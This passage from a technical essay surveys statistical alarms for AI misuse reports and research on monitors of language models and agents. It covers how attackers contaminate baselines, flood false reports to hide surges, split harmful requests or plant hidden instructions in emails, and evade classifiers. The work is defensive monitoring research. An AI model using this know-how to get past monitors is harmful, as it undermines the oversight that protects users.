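A second screening model could also direct reviewers to conversations that are more likely to involve misuse. Suppose it selects 1% of traffic, and this group normally contains half of all misuse. If misuse doubles and half of it still falls in the group, the share of the group's conversations that involve misuse rises from 5% to 10%, and reviewers need to read only about 330 of them to detect the increase. But if the new misuse falls outside the group, these reviews won't detect it, so some of the sample has to remain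 completely random.

Statisticians have ways to combine the two kinds of review without bias. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes earlier methods that use a model's predictions to decide which cases people should label, then weight each label by one divided by its chance of selection. A conversation with a one in ten chance of review counts ten times if somebody reads it, and one that reviewers always read counts once. The correction works only if every conversation has some chance of selection.

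*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines a few human labels with model predictions for the remaining data. In one experiment, the researchers simulated drift by corrupting a growing share of the labels in a data stream. Two versions of their method detected the drift much sooner than a test that used the same labelled examples without predictions. None of the three raised a false alarm when nothing changed. In misuse monitoring, the advantage would probably shrink when it matters most, because attackers who get past the classifier may also make the predictions less informative.

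### Contaminated baselines and false reports

Attackers can also influence the baseline. A campaign that is already under way when the operator estimates the baseline becomes part of it, as does a surge that begins right after a launch. A baseline that the operator keeps updating is even more vulnerable. If misuse grows by 2% a week and the operator resets the baseline every Monday to the previous week's average, the rate is never more than about 2% above the baseline. The alarm rarely sounds, but after a year the baseline has risen from 20 to 56. Ordinary traffic growth looks the same, which is why operators update baselines. It is safer to track the share of conversations that are flagged, keep an old period as a fixed reference, and have somebody explain any lasting increase before it is added to the baseline.

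Other methods allow for some bad data in the stream being tested. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) describes a test supermartingale that stays valid even if an adversary responds to earlier observations by shifting the distribution of each new one by a limited amount. It extends Peter Huber's 1965 test, which limits how much any single observation can contribute.

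A simple version for hourly counts caps the likelihood ratio at 19.6, its value for 32 reports, and divides the result by 0.975. In a normal hour, the capped ratio averages 0.777. If there is also up to a 1% chance that the count could be arbitrary, this adds at most 1% of 19.6, or 0.196. The total is at most 0.973, so the expected increment after the division is below 1.

With this cap, a single hour can't set off the alarm after a quiet period, even if it brings 10,000 reports. It takes at least three busy hours, and the delay for a surge to 30 rises only from roughly 3.2 hours to 4.2. Allowing for more contamination makes small rises undetectable. If 5% of each hour's distribution can be arbitrary, a lasting rise of half a report an hour fits within the null, so no amount of data can reveal it. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues,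 2026) shows that the best achievable delay in such settings depends on the size and timing of the change and the level of contamination.

The cap does little against a flood of false reports that lasts for days, because nearly every hour is then contaminated. An attacker could use a flood to exhaust the reviewers, hide a real surge or get somebody else's account banned. There is little public evidence of such attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user listed abusive reporting of dissidents' accounts among many tactics, but those reports went to social media platforms, not to an AI company.

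A flood of false complaints sets off the alarm almost at once. Statistically this is a correct detection, because the stream has changed, so the limit on false alarms offers no protection. The bigger problem is that the flood can then hide a real increase. If it adds a steady 100 reports an hour and the operator raises the baseline from 20 to 120, a real increase of 10 an hour takes about 17 hours to detect instead of three. If the flood varies unpredictably, the increase may be impossible to detect in the total.

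Keeping user complaints and classifier flags in separate streams limits the damage from false complaints. Suppose each stream normally brings 10 reports an hour, and the operator gives each its own score with a threshold of 2,000, which keeps the combined average run length at 1,000 hours or more. If misuse rises by half, the classifier stream alone raises an alarm after about seven hours, however many false complaints arrive. The operator can also cap how many complaints count from one account, though this helps less against attackers with many accounts.

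### How bans and filter updates change the counts

An alarm leads to bans and new filters, which change the later data. Bans that only reduce the number of reports can't cause false alarms unless the operator lowers the baseline to match. Suppose a wave of bans reduces reports from 20 an hour to 15, and the operator resets the baseline to 15. When the banned users return with new accounts and the rate goes back to 20, the alarm sounds after about nine hours, even though misuse is no higher than before the bans.

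Even a small improvement to a filter can have a similar effect. If retraining raises the share of jailbreaks caught from 94.5% to 99.8%, 20 correct flags an hour become about 21, and the linear bet with λ near 1 will eventually detect the increase.

Blocking can increase the counts much more if people try again. Suppose five of the 20 reports an hour come from people using a technique that a new filter blocks, and each of them makes three attempts before giving up. The operator then receives 15 reports an hour from these people and 15 from everyone else. The total is 30 an hour, the same as during the surge in the running example, although successful misuse has gone down.

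A fall in flags after an update is equally hard to interpret. Attackers may have given up, learned to avoid the filter, or moved to another model. OpenAI's report describes an example of the last. The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused, which would look like a success in OpenAI's alarm data. But status reports that the user later asked ChatGPT to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

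Other threat reports from 2026 support the point that some attackers adapt. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, sophisticated actors continually test its safeguards and try to evade detection. Anthropic used what it learned from each case to strengthen those safeguards. One espionage group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware when they did. These were other companies' products, not Anthropic's filters, but the case shows how quickly a response to detection can become routine. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a network of accounts whose operators had tried to disguise their origin.

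These companies chose their cases because they were notable or new, and Anthropic says that they aren't typical misuse. The cases are good evidence that adaptation happens but weak evidence of how common it is. Many of the people behind ordinary flags may never adapt, like the WildChat users who pasted the same few prompts thousands of times.

An operator can prepare for feedback by logging every ban wave and filter update next to the hourly counts, and by running the random audits at a constant rate. If flags fall after an update and the audits also find less misuse, the update probably worked. If the audits find as much misuse as before, the classifier is missing more of it.

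## Sequential tests tried on language models

Researchers have run sequential tests on language models' answers, single conversations, and streams of jailbreak prompts. Several of these tests use the betting methods described above, so they give some idea of how well the guarantees hold on real model output.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the purpose of that training. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the current model with a saved reference version. An auditor sends each prompt to both versions, and a program scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two score distributions differ by at most a tolerance ε.

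Before each batch of prompts, a small neural network φ, trained on the earlier batches, tries to tell the two models' scores apart. Each prompt then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

L = (1 + φ(reference score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε.

The network's output stays between −½ and ½, so L can't be negative. The distance between the two distributions is the largest average gap that any allowed network could produce between them. Under the null this gap is at most ε, so L has mean at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The proof also assumes that each new batch is independent of the past, which is easy to arrange here because the auditor chooses the prompts.

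Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models and saved ten altered versions of each. With no tolerance and a 5% limit on false alarms, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that differed more. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. Each model had only 24 such runs, so a rate below 5% means at most one false alarm per model.

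Richter and colleagues set the tolerance ε to the distance that a change in sampling settings alone produces, and the test still flagged all five models that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. At two larger tolerances, it wrongly flagged one of these models in 3 of 24 runs. A test with a true error rate of 5% would make at least three such errors in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so this isn't much evidence of a fault.

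This kind of audit suits a planned model update, but it would miss the surge in the running example, because a new jailbreak doesn't change how either version answers the auditor's prompts. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed for changes confined to rare inputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also focuses on the model, testing whether the parameters behind a public interface have changed between two dates.

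### Inside one conversation or agent run

A second model, called a verifier, can score an AI agent's progress after each step of a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to test the null hypothesis that the run will succeed. The bet is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the scores so far among failed runs divided by their probability among successful runs. The ratio covers the whole sequence, so the scores within a run can depend on one another in any way.

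Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with classifiers trained on past runs because they don't know both distributions. If they did, the ratio would be a test martingale and Ville's inequality would limit false alarms. An estimated ratio can have a mean above 1 under the null, and then the inequality no longer applies.

They replace it with a threshold taken from data. They set aside some successful runs, note the highest value the estimated ratio reached in each, and choose a threshold that few successful runs would cross. The new guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, at most a share α of future successful runs will set off the alarm. It requires past and future runs to be independent draws from the same distribution.

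The table gives results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, with false alarms limited to 40%.

| Method | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, randomised version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from past runs | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores, threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |

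A rate of 41% is barely over the limit, but *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also found that E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded stricter limits of 5% and 10% on maths solutions by the model Mistral 7B. The version with a threshold set from past runs stayed within its limits.

Schirmer and colleagues tested a simpler monitor, which raises the alarm as soon as the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using labelled past examples, assuming that these are exchangeable with future ones. On the maths problems, the monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, much earlier than E-valuator, but E-valuator caught more of them.

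They also tested the monitors on conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. False alarms stayed within the limits, but the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations when the verifier was a general-purpose safety classifier. On another dataset, with a classifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all the harmful conversations. The quality of the scores seems to have mattered more than the choice of test.

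To set the threshold for misuse reports in the same way, an operator would use normal weeks of reports in place of successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues give the minimum number of past runs as ln δ / ln(1 − α), and in their experiments they assign 90% of the total error allowance to α and 10% to δ. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000 per week, the operator would need about 10,200 normal weeks, or nearly 200 years. A limit of 16.8% per week, which an e-detector with b = 1,000 guarantees, would require only 25. However, the weeks would have to be independent and alike, which isn't possible for a growing service.

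Other monitors use CUSUM to add up evidence over a conversation. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to each turn's risk score, after subtracting the average score of harmless conversations. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited jailbreak defences in *Breaking the Assumptions* and found that a CUSUM monitor caught only 12% of successful jailbreaks (306 of 2,526) and raised false alarms on 15% of clean conversations (523 of 3,474).

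A monitor can also raise an alarm at the wrong time, so Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, score both whether a monitor flags a record and when it first does so. Their benchmark has about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and in others the agent reads an email or web page with a harmful instruction hidden in it. Each harmful record has a labelled window, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal.

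Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor set-ups using the AUC, the probability that a harmful record gets a higher suspicion score than a harmless one. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on hidden instructions. A monitor that judged the conversation's content scored 0.52 on hidden instructions, about the same as chance.

Timing was much worse. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless records, the monitors that judged actions raised their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of the split requests. Most of the other flags came too early. Many monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of matching records in which the agent refused as soon as the harm began. An operator who counts such flags would see reports rise when more people attempt misuse that the agent refuses.

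These are tests of classifiers with a cutoff and have no anytime-valid guarantee. The data are also synthetic. One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the completions and simulated the tools, and language models labelled where the harm began in the split requests. When a different model relabelled 40 records, it picked the same message as the original label in 67.5% of them.

### Streams of prompts and documents

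Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, come closer to the problem of misuse reports because they monitor a stream of attack prompts for a new method. Their null hypothesis is that the current prompts come from one of several known attack methods, so a switch between known methods is not supposed to set off the alarm. An operator might similarly treat familiar campaigns as ordinary.

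The detectors compare each prompt's representation inside the target model with examples of every known jailbreak method, and raise an alarm only when none of them fits. A Shiryaev–Roberts-type detector found 64.8% of the new methods. One that used only recent prompts found 45.8%, but the previous method stopped affecting its results after 12 prompts. Used on top of existing filters, either detector sent another 7% to 10% of the originally successful jailbreaks for stricter checks.

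Copied prompts would violate the theory's assumption that prompts are independent between switches. The stream also contains only attacks, so the null hypothesis would still be true if the number of attacks by a known method doubled.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the published method closest to the alarm in the running example. It presents e-detectors for text and images and tests them on three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes. The null hypothesis is that the observations are independent and their distribution never changes.

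Before each observation, the gambler picks a feature that might have become more common, such as a certain topic. The bet compares the feature's value in the new observation with its average in a calibration set of normal examples. This average is an estimate, so the guaranteed average run length holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. In the experiments, 30 examples were enough to control false alarms well. Gamblers who kept revising their choice of feature detected changes faster than those with a fixed choice.

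This could help an operator identify what is new about a batch of reports. But the calibration set has to represent normal traffic for as long as the alarm runs, and the independence assumption rules out the clusters that make misuse reports difficult to monitor.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows what can happen when such an assumption fails. It concerns models that keep adjusting to incoming data, with a betting test to decide when they should. The researchers replayed the saved evidence from 405 runs without any real change through CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors. Both detectors raised false alarms in all 405 runs, even with the threshold at 100,000. With a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector raised a median of 320 false alarms per run in one group of 135 runs. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem because the p-values used for the bets were not exchangeable.

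### Should interactions count as dependent?

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat a model's interactions as one dependent process. Each interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback, and the next prompt may depend on everything before it. Users adapt to earlier answers, companies update their models, and tools feed results back into later prompts. This makes exchangeability hard to defend, so an alarm should test for a change in the distribution of the next score given the past.

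The linear bet uses the same condition, with a score in place of a count. The argument seems right for misuse reports, which often come in clusters. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) supports it with a similar point about evaluations, where requests can share users, incidents and stored results, so 2,000 responses may carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials. If the responses came in groups of five with identical outcomes, they would be equivalent to only 400 independent trials.

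But Xie's paper is a discussion without an experiment, and it leaves to others the hardest step, which is estimating how the next hour depends on the past. Even a correct forecast can slow detection a lot, as in the earlier examples. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) takes up Xie's proposal on a much smaller scale, using CUSUM to find the point within a single answer where a model starts making things up.

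### Why report counts are a different problem

| Study | What the test watches | Null hypothesis | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues | Paired answers from two models | Score distributions differ by at most ε | New batches are independent of earlier ones |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | Steps in one agent run | The run will succeed | Any dependence within a run; runs are independent |
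| Schirmer and colleagues | Steps or turns in one output or conversation | The output is safe | Past and future examples are exchangeable |
| Pramod and colleagues | Messages in one agent run | No formal null | No formal assumption |
| Qian and colleagues | A stream of attack prompts | A known method produced the prompts | Prompts are independent between switches |
| Zhou and colleagues | A stream of texts or images | The distribution never changes | Observations are independent |

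A test on single conversations restarts with each one, and its developers can check it against thousands of labelled examples. An operator who counts reports has one long stream, in which the conversations affect one another. Even a monitor that works perfectly on every conversation may give no guarantee about the hourly total of reports, because that total also depends on how many people copy the same prompt.

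The start of the change is also much easier to identify in these experiments. Richter and colleagues compare models that already differ at the first prompt, and the harmful records in the benchmark have labels. In a real surge, the alarm may have been running for months before someone first used a new jailbreak, and nobody may know when that was.

Researchers also choose how common misuse is in their data. For example, half the original split-request records in the benchmark are harmful. If a service had 20,000 conversations an hour and one in 1,000 involved misuse, a monitor that flags 10% of harmless conversations would produce about 2,000 false flags an hour, compared with 20 cases of misuse. The classifier's error rate may also drift, as it did in the jailbreak data from 2023.

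No published study appears to have used an e-detector on an AI provider's misuse reports. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 found none. The searches didn't cover news or company websites, and a provider could be running such an alarm without disclosing it.

### The missing experiment

A provider could test the alarm on its own records by replaying an old log of reports, with known incidents, as if it were arriving live:

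1. List the incidents and their start times from evidence other than the hourly counts, such as the date when somebody first posted a prompt.
2. Choose the baseline, the bet and the threshold using only the first few months of the log, then leave them alone.
3. Feed in the remaining reports in the order they arrived, so that late complaints stay late.
4. Compare the false alarms and the detection delays with what the theory promised.

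With b = 1,000, a year without incidents should bring at most about nine false alarms on average. If they came independently at that steady rate, 15 or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so a count that high would suggest that an assumption had failed. If false alarms are independent and steady, 3,000 hours (about four months) without one would be good evidence that the average run length is at least 1,000 hours.

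The stricter guarantee is nearly impossible to confirm this way. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent logs, all without a false alarm. A single log can't confirm the guarantee, though a false alarm on it would cast doubt on the guarantee.

The likelihood-ratio alarm should take at most 5.2 hours on average to detect a jump from 20 reports an hour to 30. The delay typically varies by about two hours from surge to surge, so ten surges of that size would be enough to estimate the average to within roughly an hour. But real incidents differ in size, and many build up slowly. It would be useful to run the crude cutoff of 36 reports on the same log and to check when the company's own staff first noticed each incident.

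The list of incidents is the weakest part of the design, because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed. If the alarm detects a surge that everyone missed, the replay will count that alarm as false. Reviewers should read conversations from the hours before each unexplained alarm, mixed with conversations from randomly chosen quiet hours, without knowing which are which. The provider could also copy the reports from a real incident into a quiet month, as Enki and colleagues did with disease outbreaks. The start time would then be certain, and the background traffic would still be real.

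If there are too many false alarms, a second replay with the hours in random order can help find the cause. Shuffling keeps every hourly count but breaks up busy spells and daily cycles. If the false alarms mostly disappear, the order of the counts caused them, and the operator needs a better forecast or a bet on the flagged share. If they persist, probably either the hourly counts vary more than the bet allows or the baseline is too low.

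Anyone could do part of this without a provider's help, by measuring how often each bet raises an alarm on WildChat's flagged messages. But WildChat has no list of incidents, so researchers couldn't use it to determine which alarms were false or how long detection took. A provider could make that possible by publishing hourly counts of reports and campaigns, along with the incidents' start times, without releasing any conversations. It might want to wait some months before publishing, since attackers would learn from recent counts what it had noticed.

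A replay can't show how people would have reacted to the alarm. The old log contains the bans and filter updates the provider made at the time, and it stays the same even where an alarm would have led to a different response. To measure those reactions, the provider would have to run the alarm on live traffic and act on it, perhaps after a few months of only recording when it would have sounded.
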